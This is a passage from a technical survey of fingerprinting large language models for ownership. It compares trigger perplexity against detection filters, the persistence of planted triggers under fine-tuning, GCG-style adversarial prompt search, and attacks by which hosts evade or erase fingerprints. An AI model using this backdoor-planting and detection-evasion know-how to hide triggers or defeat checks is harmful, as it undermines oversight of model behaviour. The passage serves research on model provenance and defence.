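| FPEdit | 43 | 39 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 1,813 | 1,290 |
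| UTF | 6,792 | 12,364 |
| ProFLingo | 15,827 | 7,560 |

The natural triggers again look like ordinary queries, unlike the garbled ones. But perplexity varies widely among the ordinary instructions. Dolly's standard deviation is more than four times its mean, and since perplexity cannot fall below 1, a small number of very high scores must account for most of that spread. A strict filter would refuse those queries even though they come from ordinary users. Dolly also scores lower than Alpaca in this comparison but higher in the one by Xu and colleagues. The two teams may have prepared the texts differently, but the reversal suggests that a threshold chosen for one setup may not work in another.

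The standard deviation of UTF's trigger perplexity is nearly twice the mean, which suggests that a few extreme triggers raise the average while others lie well below it. An owner who can choose among several triggers could use the least conspicuous ones.

### Would a filter catch Instructional Fingerprinting?

Xu and colleagues write that rare-word fingerprints such as Instructional Fingerprinting and UTF often introduce anomalies that are "easily detected by perplexity-based filters". Their table is not a test of this claim, because it gives only averages, without a filter threshold or the share of users refused.

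In *CoTSRF*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) propose setting the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found among ordinary questions, reasoning that a host wouldn't want to drive away users. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 100 queries from TRAP, 100 from their own method and a set of ordinary reasoning questions. The ordinary questions averaged 75.7, with a maximum of 1,204.5. TRAP's queries averaged 16,467, with a minimum of 1,989.5. On these samples, the filter would refuse every TRAP query and no ordinary question, and the ROC curve has an AUC of 1.

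Under GPT-2, the average perplexity of Instructional Fingerprinting triggers is 245, about a fifth of that threshold, so a typical trigger would pass. With LLaMA 3 as the scoring model, the average rises to 1,048 while that of ordinary Alpaca instructions falls, so a host could probably set a much lower threshold and catch most of the triggers. The claim that these triggers are easy to detect may therefore hold for one filter but not another.

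The threshold of 1,204.5 is also rather lenient and not very stable, because it depends on one ordinary question that scored sixteen times the average. A sample of a million queries would almost certainly include an ordinary question with a higher score. To avoid refusing any such question, a host would have to raise the threshold, perhaps beyond TRAP's least conspicuous query. A host that accepted a few false refusals could set a lower threshold, which might catch Instructional Fingerprinting. Testing this would require the full ROC curve for Instructional Fingerprinting's keys against realistic traffic, not just averages.

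### Why optimized prompts score worst

TRAP and ProFLingo use prompts with the highest perplexities of any method in these comparisons, although they leave the model's weights unchanged. With a planted fingerprint, the owner can choose almost any trigger because training adjusts the weights to fit it. When the weights stay fixed, the owner must find a string that pushes this particular model towards an answer it would not normally give, and a sensible sentence is unlikely to do so.

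Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, start from simple questions and pair each with a wrong answer. For "Where does the sun rise?" the wrong answer is "north". The owner then searches for a prefix $r$ that minimizes

$$L(r)=-\sum_{h\in H}\log p\big(t \mid h[\,r \,\|\, s \,\|\, q\,]\big),$$

where $q$ is the question, $t$ the wrong answer, and $s$ the phrase "simply answer:". $H$ is a set of prompt templates, since the owner doesn't know what text the host will place around a user's query, and $h[\cdot]$ is the result of inserting the query into one of them. The search begins with random tokens. At each position it calculates which replacements should reduce the loss most, tries some of them, and repeats the process. The loss depends only on the wrong answer and contains no reward for readable text.

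Jin and colleagues go further by deliberately removing meaning from the prefix. They allow only tokens that are word fragments, and they ban keywords of the wrong answer, such as "north". If a prefix carried a recognizable hint, unrelated models might give the wrong answer too, and the test would wrongly implicate innocent developers. One printed prefix for Llama 2 7B begins "igoavenquestcionesTasksIND" and continues like this until the question about the sun. The method gives up stealth to gain reliability and to work on models that have already been released or leaked, when it is too late for the owner to plant anything.

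TRAP uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search procedure that researchers first developed to find strings that make a chatbot break its safety rules. Like ProFLingo's search, it replaces tokens to make the desired answer more likely, regardless of how the text reads.

The fingerprint also works better when the search has more tokens to adjust. In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GCG on Llama 2 7B and obtained the set answer to 54% of their queries with 32 adjustable tokens and 78% with 64. An owner who used fewer of these strange tokens to make the fingerprint less visible would also make it less effective.

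### SRAF: hiding the strange part in a table

SRAF still uses strange tokens in its query, but it puts them in the cells of a small table rather than in one continuous string. The table is written in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks columns with vertical bars. The standard version has eight cells with eight adjustable tokens each. The search changes only these tokens, while the bars and column headings stay fixed.

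According to the developers, language models have seen many tables in training, and unusual strings are more common inside a table cell than in the middle of a sentence. The scoring model should therefore give the same tokens a higher probability in a table. The bars and headings probably also lower the average because they are easy to predict, as the ten ordinary tokens do in the worked example.

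The log perplexities of TRAP and ProFLingo fell mostly between 7 and 10, which corresponds to perplexities of roughly 1,100 to 22,000. SRAF's scores largely overlapped with those of natural prompts, but they depended on the design of the table. With 64 adjustable tokens in every design, perplexity was 438 with meaningful column headings, 562 with random headings, and 735 with eight rows of a single cell. The average success rate on Llama 2 and four of its derivatives stayed between 59% and 63% throughout, so the owner can lower the perplexity with almost no effect on how well the fingerprint works.

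However, even a perplexity of 438 is well above the GPT-2 averages that Xu and colleagues found for Alpaca and Dolly, and above their figure of 245 for Instructional Fingerprinting. Comparisons between papers are rough, but it is odd to call triggers that score 245 easy to detect and triggers that score 438 stealthy. All of SRAF's table designs would get through a filter with a threshold of 1,204.5. A host would have a better chance of catching them if it scored each cell separately or looked for tables full of word fragments.

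SRAF also optimizes each query on several related models and under several prompt templates at once, so that the fingerprint depends less on any one version. In the best setup, adding a pruned relative of Llama 2 and a second template raised the success rate on Vicuna, a fine-tuned derivative, from 14% to 56%. Unrelated models also gave the set answer more often, with the rate rising from 0.3% to 3.5% on average and to 8% on Qwen2.5 7B. An owner would therefore need to compare a suspect's success rate with that of unrelated models before accusing anyone.

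### CoTSRF: ordinary questions and the style of the answers

CoTSRF avoids strange queries. The owner asks reasoning questions and adds a common instruction to plan and solve the problem step by step. Ren and colleagues found that these queries had an average perplexity of 28.4 under GPT-2. The highest was 61.3, below the average for the ordinary questions. A perplexity filter strict enough to stop these queries would be useless to a host because it would also block ordinary questions.

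The evidence is in the model's reasoning, known as its chain of thought. The owner collects several answers to each question from its own model and from unrelated models, then uses them to train a separate model, called an extractor, to convert each answer into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists for the owner's model closer together and pushes the lists for other models away.

To test a suspect, the owner measures two distances for each question. One is between two answers from the owner's model, and the other is between a third answer from that model and the suspect's answer. Over 50 or 100 questions this produces two distributions, $D^S$ for the owner's model alone and $D^V$ for the comparison with the suspect. The owner then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

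$$\mathrm{KL}(D^S\,\|\,D^V)=\sum_{d} D^S(d)\,\log\frac{D^S(d)}{D^V(d)}.$$

A copy should show a small divergence, because its answers differ from the owner's no more than the owner's answers differ among themselves. With 100 questions and a threshold of 85, the divergence for Llama 2 7B Chat was 5.9 for a copy and 425.8 for another model. The method identified every copy of the three models tested and misidentified no other model as a copy.

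The choice of models makes this result harder to interpret. When Ren and colleagues tested Vicuna 7B v1.3, they counted Guanaco 7B as unrelated, and vice versa, although both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's first LLaMA. If the extractor can tell them apart, it is responding at least partly to what fine-tuning added, and Meta might not be able to use it to show that both came from LLaMA. In a separate test, though, the method still recognized Llama 2 7B Chat after further LoRA fine-tuning on a public set of conversations.

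Sampling settings can also cause false accusations. The temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At a very high temperature of 1.8, the test for Guanaco wrongly identified unrelated models as copies 85.5% of the time. At temperatures up to 1.4, it did so at most 1% of the time. Few services would use a temperature of 1.8, since it makes the answers much worse.

### Language models as judges

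A host can also ask a capable language model to judge whether a query looks suspicious. Surrounding strange text with ordinary words hides it less well from this judge, which doesn't reduce the query to an average. The judge can check replies too. ProFLingo's example reply that the sun rises in the north is fluent English, so a perplexity filter might well let it through, but a judge could recognize it as absurd.

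Gloaguen and colleagues tested this kind of filter with GPT-5-mini. They asked it to classify queries and replies as ordinary or as part of a fingerprint test, using instructions that were worded to keep false positives low and not tailored to any one method. The ordinary examples were 1,000 Alpaca queries and the replies of an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. The fingerprint examples came from Instructional Fingerprinting, Scalable Fingerprinting and their own method. Scalable Fingerprinting plants inaccurate replies to general questions, while their method plants a statistical watermark in the model's answers to French queries.

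The judge wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the ordinary examples. It detected both the queries and the replies of Instructional Fingerprinting, whose keys and answer were random strings in this test. But it flagged none of the other two methods' queries and a fairly low share of their replies. The common claim about garbled triggers therefore holds better for a judge than for GPT-2 with a lenient threshold, and natural queries escape both kinds of filter.

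A filter with a false positive rate of nearly 3% could still wrongly refuse almost 30,000 requests a day on a service that receives a million. The host would also have to pay for a second model to examine every query. Alpaca's instructions are tidier than much of what people type into a chatbot, so the false positive rate on real traffic could be higher.

Gloaguen and colleagues gave the judge no details of the individual methods, but a host that suspected a particular method could write more specific instructions. The host could also look for patterns across queries. CoTSRF sends up to 100 reasoning questions with the same instruction, and the watermark test uses 1,000 questions in French. Even if no single question looked odd, the whole series might if it came from one account in a short time. An owner could make the series harder to notice by spreading it over several accounts and a longer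 period.

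## Why fingerprints that resist removal tend to look unnatural

An owner could get past a perplexity filter by using an ordinary question as the trigger, but the usual objection is that such a fingerprint would not last. Fine-tuning on ordinary text changes how a model answers ordinary questions, so it may overwrite the fingerprint's set answer. Later training will seldom change the answer to a string that nobody ever writes. By this argument, an owner who wants the fingerprint to persist has to use gibberish, which a host can recognize.

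This explanation is plausible, and several measurements support parts of it. But rarity can't be the whole cause, because some rare triggers disappear and some common ones survive.

### How fine-tuning overwrites an answer

Suppose an owner uses Chain & Hash to plant a secret question about Jupiter's atmosphere with the fixed answer "Sure". A host then fine-tunes a stolen copy on thousands of ordinary questions and answers, including a few about planets. The secret question isn't among them, but the planet examples train the model to begin its replies with a fact. The model uses the same weights for the secret question, so "Sure" becomes less likely as its answer.

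Gradients describe this effect more exactly. The gradient of a loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so that the loss falls. If $L_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the loss on the host's data, $L_{\mathrm{fp}}$ the loss on the fingerprint pairs and $\eta$ the size of a small training step, the step changes the fingerprint loss by about

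$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{fp}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{fp}}\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{ft}} = -\eta\,\lVert\nabla L_{\mathrm{fp}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert\cos\varphi.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine, the gradient similarity, lies between −1 and 1. The host's training weakens the fingerprint when the similarity is negative, has almost no effect on it when the similarity is zero, and strengthens it when the similarity is positive.

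A rare trigger should bring the similarity close to zero. If a token never occurs in the host's data, fine-tuning leaves that token's input embedding almost unchanged. Cai and colleagues rely on this in UTF, which builds its trigger from under-trained tokens. They argue that these tokens are unlikely to appear in typical fine-tuning data, so later training should leave the planted association intact.

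Cai and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat by fine-tuning the fingerprinted model separately on four datasets: school mathematics problems, the Dolly instructions, 100,000 ShareGPT conversations and 200,000 multilingual examples. The model still gave the set answer every time. They also say the fingerprint survived in Vicuna and AmberChat, but they give no such result for Gemma 7B, the fourth model in their study.

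The result is consistent with the argument but is a weak test of it. Each model had only one fingerprint pair, so the success rate could only be 0% or 100%. Cai and colleagues also didn't test a natural trigger under the same fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the under-trained tokens were responsible for the result.

### Measuring the distance from the host's data

Better evidence comes from an older experiment with BERT, a model that researchers mostly used for classifying text. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) planted triggers that gave any text containing them a fixed internal representation, so a classifier built on the model would assign the same label to all such texts. After fine-tuning, they measured how often each trigger still forced its label.

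To vary the distance between the triggers and the fine-tuning data, they linked every token in the vocabulary to the 500 tokens with the most similar embeddings. They then sorted tokens into four levels. The first level contained tokens that occurred in the fine-tuning data, the second contained neighbors of those tokens, and so on. They used six random tokens from each level as triggers.

Triggers that occurred in the data survived much less often than the others, with a success rate below 20% on a collection of spam and ordinary email. As the distance grew, the average success rate rose and the results varied less. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than UTF's result does, because Zhang and colleagues changed the distance gradually and kept the rest of the method the same. However, their triggers were single tokens in a classifier, whereas a generative model has to reproduce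 a whole answer.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports how similar the gradients of a planted task are to those of ordinary fine-tuning in language models. With a standard trigger, the similarity was 0.20, and the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on movie reviews. A trigger selected to make the two gradients point in similar directions still worked 100% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

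The paper describes the standard trigger's gradients as conflicting with the fine-tuning, but 0.20 is positive, so by the formula above, a small training step should have strengthened that trigger slightly. The mismatch may arise because the researchers compared gradients only at the token embeddings, which hold a small share of the model's parameters. The formula also describes a single small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. The measurement is good evidence that alignment helps a trigger survive, but it doesn't provide a cut-off below which triggers fail.

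It also shows that a trigger can persist without being rare. The aligned trigger survived because the host's training pushed the model in the same direction as the fingerprint did, whereas UTF's tokens are supposed to survive because that training has nothing to do with them.

### Common words that survive

If a trigger's frequency in the fine-tuning data determined whether a model forgets it, the word "the" would be a very poor trigger. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, another study of BERT, tested "the" and eight other common words. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 8,000 Amazon reviews, then counted how many copies of a trigger they had to insert into a review to change its label. The fewer copies they needed, the better the trigger had survived.

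In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), "the" occurred 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data but needed only 1.72 copies on average. "Useful" occurred 128 times and needed 3.46. Words that express an opinion needed many more copies, with 8.40 for "great" and 14.8 for "bad", although both were far less common than "the".

The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning a model to recognize opinions changes how it treats opinion words but leaves its treatment of "the" mostly unchanged. If so, a word's relevance to the host's task matters more than its frequency. However, the model responded to "the" only when a text contained enough of it, so the trigger was an unusual density of a common word, which is less natural than the word alone.

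Rarity may still have helped a little. In the same study, nine obscure words such as "solipsism" and "pulchritude" needed 2.40 copies on average on the Amazon reviews, against 3.03 for the nine common words. This difference is much smaller than the one between "the" and "bad". It also doesn't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, because all nine common words occurred in the fine-tuning data and would have belonged to their first level.

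Even a trigger that never occurs in the host's data can fail. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) points out that fine-tuning may leave the embeddings of rare tokens unchanged but still alters the connections inside the model. The trigger passes through those connections too, so if they change enough, the model no longer gives the planted response.

The amount of fine-tuning also matters. In the Amazon experiments, most triggers kept their strength when the dataset was small, but most had weakened by 128,000 reviews, and none remained useful at 512,000. Repeating the same reviews weakened the triggers much less than adding new reviews did. A claim that a fingerprint "persists" therefore applies only up to roughly the amount and variety of data its developers tried.

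### What survived with the Simple Template

Instructional Fingerprinting compared several triggers in eleven generative models. Ten of the fingerprinted models were then fine-tuned on five datasets each and Vicuna on one, which produced 51 modified models. Each was trained on between about 45,000 and 219,000 examples, counting repetitions. The table gives the share of triggers that still worked. It lists mT5 separately because its results often differ from the rest. This may be because mT5 was the only model in the group with a separate encoder for reading the input.

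| Trigger | Full fine-tuning, ten models | Full fine-tuning, mT5 | Adapter, ten models | Adapter, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 0% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| "I watched this 3D movie" | 14–30% | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| "green idea nose" | 14–30% | 32% | 14–38% | 40% |
| "FINGERPRINT" alone | 32–40% | 38% | 68–78% | 52% |
| Long secret with "FINGERPRINT" | 32–44% | 78% | 100% | 100% |

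The rare token "cf" did worst of all, so rarity alone does not make a fingerprint robust. Part of the reason may be that the models never learned it properly, since *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports poor memorization of short triggers even before further fine-tuning. The 0% therefore combines failed planting with later forgetting, and does not show that fine-tuning erased "cf" in every case.

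The results for the long secrets only weakly support the case for gibberish. Under full fine-tuning, the long secrets survived about twice as often as the natural sentence, but most of that advantage was present without any garbled text. Across the ten models, the single English word "FINGERPRINT" survived 37% of the time on average when used alone, compared with 41% when a long secret came before it.

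The developers credit the better persistence to longer triggers, but that can't explain why a one-word trigger persists. Something about its role as an instruction may have helped instead. The developers say that instruction-style pairs seem particularly hard to forget, but they leave the reason to future research.

The secrets have a much clearer advantage with the adapter, where they survived in every case while "green idea nose" mostly failed. A test with only one key on LLaMA 2 7B gave the same ranking. The secret never failed, "FINGERPRINT" failed after fine-tuning on three of the five datasets, and "green idea nose" failed after all five.

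The adapter test, however, uses only the suspect model's embeddings, so damage to its inner layers doesn't affect the result. A result of 100% means that the embeddings of the secret's tokens have stayed close enough to their original values, but the suspect model itself might still not return the answer.

The two sets of results fit the account in *Layerwise Weight Poisoning* quite well. Garbled keys do well when only changes to the embeddings matter, but they lose most of their advantage when the owner has to use the host's altered inner layers. The comparison is imperfect because the adapter variant also plants the fingerprint differently. Still, it suggests that rare tokens protect the part of the association stored in the embeddings but not the part stored in the inner layers.

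### The Dialogue Template as a counterexample

Making a trigger more natural made it harder to erase when the developers moved the secret into a readable conversation, contrary to what we would expect if unnatural triggers survive better. They used full fine-tuning to plant this Dialogue Template fingerprint in four models, then fine-tuned each model separately on three datasets. All the keys still worked in eleven of the twelve resulting models, and 75% worked in the twelfth, a version of Amber 7B. When the developers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 instead of using greedy decoding, the average success rate was between 87.5% and 100%.

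The new template can't be credited with the whole rise from about 40%, because the developers made two other changes at the same time. They calculated the loss on the answer alone instead of the whole text, and they took the ordinary training examples from a different dataset that suited the conversation format. The new loss and the new template each seemed to help, but the published figures don't show how much either contributed.

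The lower starting loss, about 1 instead of above 3, may explain this. The developers suspect that large weight changes during planting make a fingerprint easier to erase. If so, stranger pairs can be less persistent because the model's weights must change more to learn them.

The Dialogue Template shows that adding natural text need not weaken a fingerprint. But it still contains the garbled secret, so an owner couldn't conclude that a completely ordinary question would survive as well.

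The developers had another reason for using garbled text, which was to make the keys hard to guess. They write that the tokens were "not deliberately uncommon to ensure fine-tuning persistency". A host who guessed a trigger could train the model to stop responding to it, so secrecy does protect a fingerprint from removal, but not in the way the usual explanation describes. Secrecy doesn't strictly require gibberish, since a sufficiently specific English sentence is also very hard to guess.

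### Comparing natural and random keys directly

The experiments with Instructional Fingerprinting changed the length, wording and format of the trigger together. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) contains a fairer comparison. The researchers fingerprinted Llama 3.1 8B with 16-token keys and answers of one random token. The keys were coherent English sentences in one version and random strings in the other. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and checked whether the set answer was still the most likely next token.

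The random strings survived better. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning hardly changes the model's response to these strings because they are so unlike Alpaca's instructions. This is the usual explanation for the trade-off. They also found that fine-tuning on data less similar to the keys caused less forgetting, so the mechanism seems to be real, at least for answers unrelated to the question.

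The researchers then kept the English keys and changed only the answers. In a design called Perinucleus, the answer is a token that was fairly likely under the original model, but not the most likely. They planted 1,024 fingerprints with each kind of answer, with and without regularization, which is meant to keep the model close to the original. It moved the weights three-quarters of the way back to their original values after each training step. A quarter of the training data was ordinary text from the original model.

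| Answers to English keys | Regularization | Average benchmark score | Fingerprints surviving Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

With the same kind of natural key, changing the answer raised fingerprint survival from 39.8% to 97.1% without regularization and from 8.9% to 77% with it. The change also reduced the damage to the model's other abilities. The perplexity of an individual key barely predicted whether the model would forget the fingerprint, but forgotten fingerprints tended to have answers with a lower probability in the fingerprinted model.

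The researchers also varied the answers' initial plausibility by using smaller Llama models to choose the Perinucleus answers they planted in an 8B model. Answers chosen by the 8B model itself had an average log perplexity of 5.14, or a typical probability of about 0.6%. Answers chosen by a 1B model averaged 6.12, or about 0.2%. The less plausible answers did no more harm to the model's abilities, but fewer survived fine-tuning.

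As with the Dialogue Template, fingerprints lasted longer when they required the model to depart less from its usual behavior. An owner can therefore make a fingerprint last longer either by choosing a key less like the text a host is likely to train on, which makes the query look strange, or by choosing an answer closer to what the model might have said anyway, which does not.

### Persistence and overconfidence

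Even when a fingerprint's queries look natural, the host may detect it by examining the model's answers and their probabilities. A trigger-response fingerprint lasts longer if the model assigns a very high probability to the preset answer, but that probability may be much higher than the ones it assigns to its replies to ordinary questions.

A short calculation shows why confidence helps. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. If the set answer $y$ has the score $z_y$ and its closest competitor $r$ has the score $z_r$, then

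$$z_y-z_r=\log\frac{p_y}{p_r}.$$

With greedy decoding, the fingerprint works until fine-tuning closes this gap. If the set answer has a probability of 0.99 and its competitor 0.005, the gap is about 5.3. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the gap is only about 0.5. The model gives the set answer in both cases, so a test before release would show a 100% success rate for either fingerprint. But fine-tuning would have to shift the scores about ten times as far to break the more confident one.

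Strong overfitting makes the model confident in the fingerprint answer, which also makes the first steps of fine-tuning less damaging to the fingerprint. The loss on a one-token answer is $-\log p_y$, and its rate of change with respect to the answer's own score is $-(1-p_y)$. This rate is −0.01 at a probability of 0.99, compared with −0.5 at a probability of 0.5, so a small drop in the score raises the loss much less when the model is confident.

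Several of the measurements fit this account. In *Scalable Fingerprinting*, regularization kept the models more useful but made their fingerprints easier to forget. Planting more fingerprints under regularization also lowered the average probability of the set answers, which left more fingerprints close to being forgotten. Similarly, *Instructional Fingerprinting* reports that planting its pairs with LoRA lowered scores on a common-sense test less than training all the weights or only the embeddings did, but that later fine-tuning erased the pairs more easily.

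When a model is trained to answer fingerprint queries with high confidence, the fingerprint is harder to remove but can be easier to detect. Nasery and colleagues observe that fingerprinted models are much more confident in their answers to fingerprint queries than in their answers to ordinary ones. They argue that an owner can't easily solve this by training less, because lower-confidence fingerprints are easier to forget, even when the host fine-tunes on unrelated data without trying to remove them. They evaded verification at least 94% of the time for nine of ten fingerprinting schemes by exploiting overconfidence and other weaknesses, with little loss of usefulness.

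Fingerprints that use natural queries can also look unnatural, because the model is too confident in its answers. Nasery and colleagues list this overconfidence as a weakness of Chain & Hash and Perinucleus, both of which can use readable questions. Chain & Hash trains the model until every set answer has a probability of at least 90%. An ordinary model would seldom give "Sure" such a high probability as the first word of its reply to an unusual question about Jupiter.

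High confidence could give a fingerprint away when many different replies would make sense, but it is not suspicious on a question like the capital of France, where any model may be just as certain. Nasery and colleagues do not list overconfidence as a weakness of FPEdit or EditMF, which plant fingerprints with techniques for editing a model's knowledge, so the problem may depend partly on how the owner plants the answer.

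### A tendency of particular designs

For queries, stealth and robustness tend to conflict, but not always. The conflict is strong when an owner attaches a random answer to an ordinary sentence, because ordinary fine-tuning then tends to weaken the fingerprint. But 97.1% of the unregularized Perinucleus fingerprints with English keys survived, so a fingerprint can persist without an unnatural trigger. An unnatural trigger doesn't guarantee persistence either, as the failure of "cf" shows.

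The link between confidence and persistence is harder to avoid in any scheme that checks for a fixed reply. That reply must still score highest after later training shifts the model's scores, so it needs some margin over the alternatives. The margin needed depends on the host's training, which the owner usually can't know in advance. An owner who prepares for heavy fine-tuning will want a larger margin than one who expects the host to serve the model almost unchanged.

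Choosing a more plausible answer also makes a fingerprint less distinctive, because unrelated models are more likely to give the same answer by chance. *Scalable Fingerprinting* accepts this in return for doing less harm to the model. The owner can compensate by planting more fingerprints and requiring many matches before accusing anyone, but each fingerprint is then less likely to survive fine-tuning. With regularization, 77% of 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. With 8,192 fingerprints, the share fell to a little over 60%, which still left about 5,000 working.

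## Planted fingerprints that use ordinary-looking queries

Perinucleus answers made natural questions much harder to forget, and other researchers have also tried to combine stealth and robustness. *ImF* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) hides the owner's mark in a fluent reply that suits the question. FPEdit writes ordinary phrases into a few layers of the model. Instead of using a fixed question, CTCC trains the model to react to a relation between messages, and DNF trains it to react to a writing style combined with a particular wording. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) mixes several languages in one sentence according to rules. Gloaguen and colleagues watermark everything the model writes in French.

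The table gives the developers' own figures for how much of each fingerprint survived. "Equal shares" means the fingerprinted model supplied half of the merged weights.

| Method | Models in the robustness tests | After further fine-tuning | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perinucleus | Llama 3.1 8B, with smaller Llamas for fine-tuning only | 77% of 1,024 pairs, or 97% without regularization | 61–74% at equal shares |
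| ImF | 15 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | 70–100% | 0–100% at equal shares |
| FPEdit | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-J 6B | 94–100% | 99% at a share of 80%, 58% at 70% (Llama 2 only) |
| CTCC | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 41–100% | Declines as the share shrinks |
| DNF, Shakespearean version | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon3 7B | 62–91% | 87–100% at equal shares |
| Code-mixing | Qwen3.5 9B and 0.8B, Llama 3.2 3B | 55–94% | Left to future work |
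| French watermark | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Detected every time | Not in the main comparison |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each team chose its own models, datasets and training settings. Results for Chain & Hash, which most of the teams used for comparison, vary widely with these choices. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its success rate was 0% on all three models in *CTCC*, but between 10% and 100% on the fifteen models that Wu and colleagues tested.

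### Answers that suit the question

To choose a Perinucleus answer, the owner ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely, skips the top tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.8 (the "nucleus"), and picks at random from the next three. For the question "What is the official language of Germany?" the likely answer is "German", and the planted one might be "Deutsch". In the original model, a planted answer always has a probability below 0.2, and the average was 0.014.

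The random choice protects other developers. An unrelated model may well favor one of the three candidates, but if the owner's choice was random and secret, the chance of matching it is at most one in three. Suppose the owner sends $M$ questions and makes an accusation only if at least $m$ answers match, where $m$ is more than a third of $M$. The probability of a false accusation is then at most

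$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{3}\right)^2\right).$$

With 100 questions and 60 required matches, this is less than one in a million.

This guarantee may not cover a heavily merged model. When the fingerprinted Llama 3.1 8B supplied only a fifth of the weights, between 4% and 12% of the answers survived, depending on the merging method and the other model. At 10%, about a hundred of the 1,024 fingerprints would still work, far fewer than the third that the formula allows for chance matches, so the owner would have to measure how often unrelated models match. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, most unrelated models gave the planted token a probability below 0.1 on most questions.

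The researchers planted up to 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant loss of performance. An owner needs many because each test may reveal a question to the host, who can then block it. Large numbers also help when an owner gives several hosts separately fingerprinted copies. Hosts who compare answers could spot any question on which their copies disagree. The researchers therefore assign each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies, so that the colluding hosts' copies all share some fingerprints. In a simulation with three colluding hosts, the owner almost always identified at least one of them when each copy carried about 500 fingerprints.

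The queries are less ordinary than the question about Germany suggests. To make them, the researchers asked a model for a sentence starting with a common word and kept the first 16 tokens. One begins "Documentation is a crucial part of any project" and breaks off mid-sentence. It should pass a perplexity filter, but few people send a chatbot hundreds of unfinished sentences.

Adding a system prompt lowered the success rate from 99% to 55%, but including such prompts in the training brought it back to 98%. Gloaguen and colleagues had much worse results with Perinucleus. They planted up to 1,024 pairs in three instruction-tuned models, fine-tuned each model in six ways, and reliably detected the fingerprint in only one of the eighteen resulting models. This may be partly because they counted a fingerprint as present only if enough answers matched, so one that partly survived could still count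 as a failure. The original experiments on persistence also used base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The high survival rates for Perinucleus challenge the trade-off, but they may not carry over to the chat models that hosts usually serve.

ImF extends the idea of a fitting answer from one token to a whole sentence. The owner creates the answer first, and begins by turning the ownership mark into a string of bits. A language model then writes the answer as a short text. At each step, the procedure sorts the candidate tokens into groups of roughly equal total probability, and the next bits of the mark decide which group the token comes from. With four groups, one token can hide two bits. The text reads like normal output because every group is about equally likely. Someone with the same model and settings can recover the bits by working out which group each token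 came from.

A model then writes a question that the text would answer. In one example, the user asks for a very short summary of discussions in scientific journals. The request lists four steps, which include mentioning fossil fuel control and noting a journal's request for anonymity. The planted answer is "Journals discussed 2014-2015 environmental issues, fossil fuels, bleaching, and anonymity".

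The owner also has to check that the original model doesn't already give exactly this reply. Wu and colleagues describe revising the question until the original model's reply differs from the planted one, but their pseudocode stops once the two are similar.

They planted ten such pairs in each of the fifteen models by training all the weights, then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca. On average, 92% of ImF's pairs survived, compared with 75% for Chain & Hash and 98% for Instructional Fingerprinting. ImF and Chain & Hash both use readable questions, but Chain & Hash answers them with unrelated stock phrases. Using related answers therefore seems to close most of the gap in survival rates between natural and garbled questions, in line with the Perinucleus results.

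Wu and colleagues also designed an attack that needs no training. The host adds a system prompt telling the model to look for signs of a fingerprint in the query and then reason toward a relevant, factual answer. This stopped every Instructional Fingerprinting trigger but no ImF trigger. It also failed against Chain & Hash, which kept a fingerprint success rate of 100% on fourteen of the fifteen models and 80% on the other. The attack worked against Chain & Hash only when Wu and colleagues planted the fingerprint with LoRA. ImF was also weaker then, with a success rate of 20% on one small Llama model. For this attack, how the owner plants the pair appears to matter at least as much as whether the answer fits the question.

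Wu and colleagues identify merging as their method's weakness. They averaged each fingerprinted model with its clean counterpart in equal shares. All ten fingerprint pairs survived in twelve models and eight of the ten survived in another, but none survived in Llama 3.2 3B or Mistral 7B. They call the results "highly unpredictable" and suspect that they depend on each model's architecture and training.

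### Writing the pair into a few layers

Wang and colleagues argue that natural triggers fade because of how owners plant them. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, whereas knowledge editing, a technique for correcting individual facts, changes only the weights that seem to store the fact being edited.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block that works a little like a lookup table. One matrix turns the model's representation of the text so far into a key $k$. A second matrix $W$ turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which influences the text the model generates next. FPEdit changes only $W$, and only in five or six early layers.

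One of its triggers is "CELEBRITY ANALOGY", with the answer "STEPHEN CURRY". The owner calculates the key $k_*$ that this trigger produces and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the answer. The change $\Delta$ to the matrix is the solution to

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta)k_*-v_*\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta K_p\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \Delta K_0=0.$$

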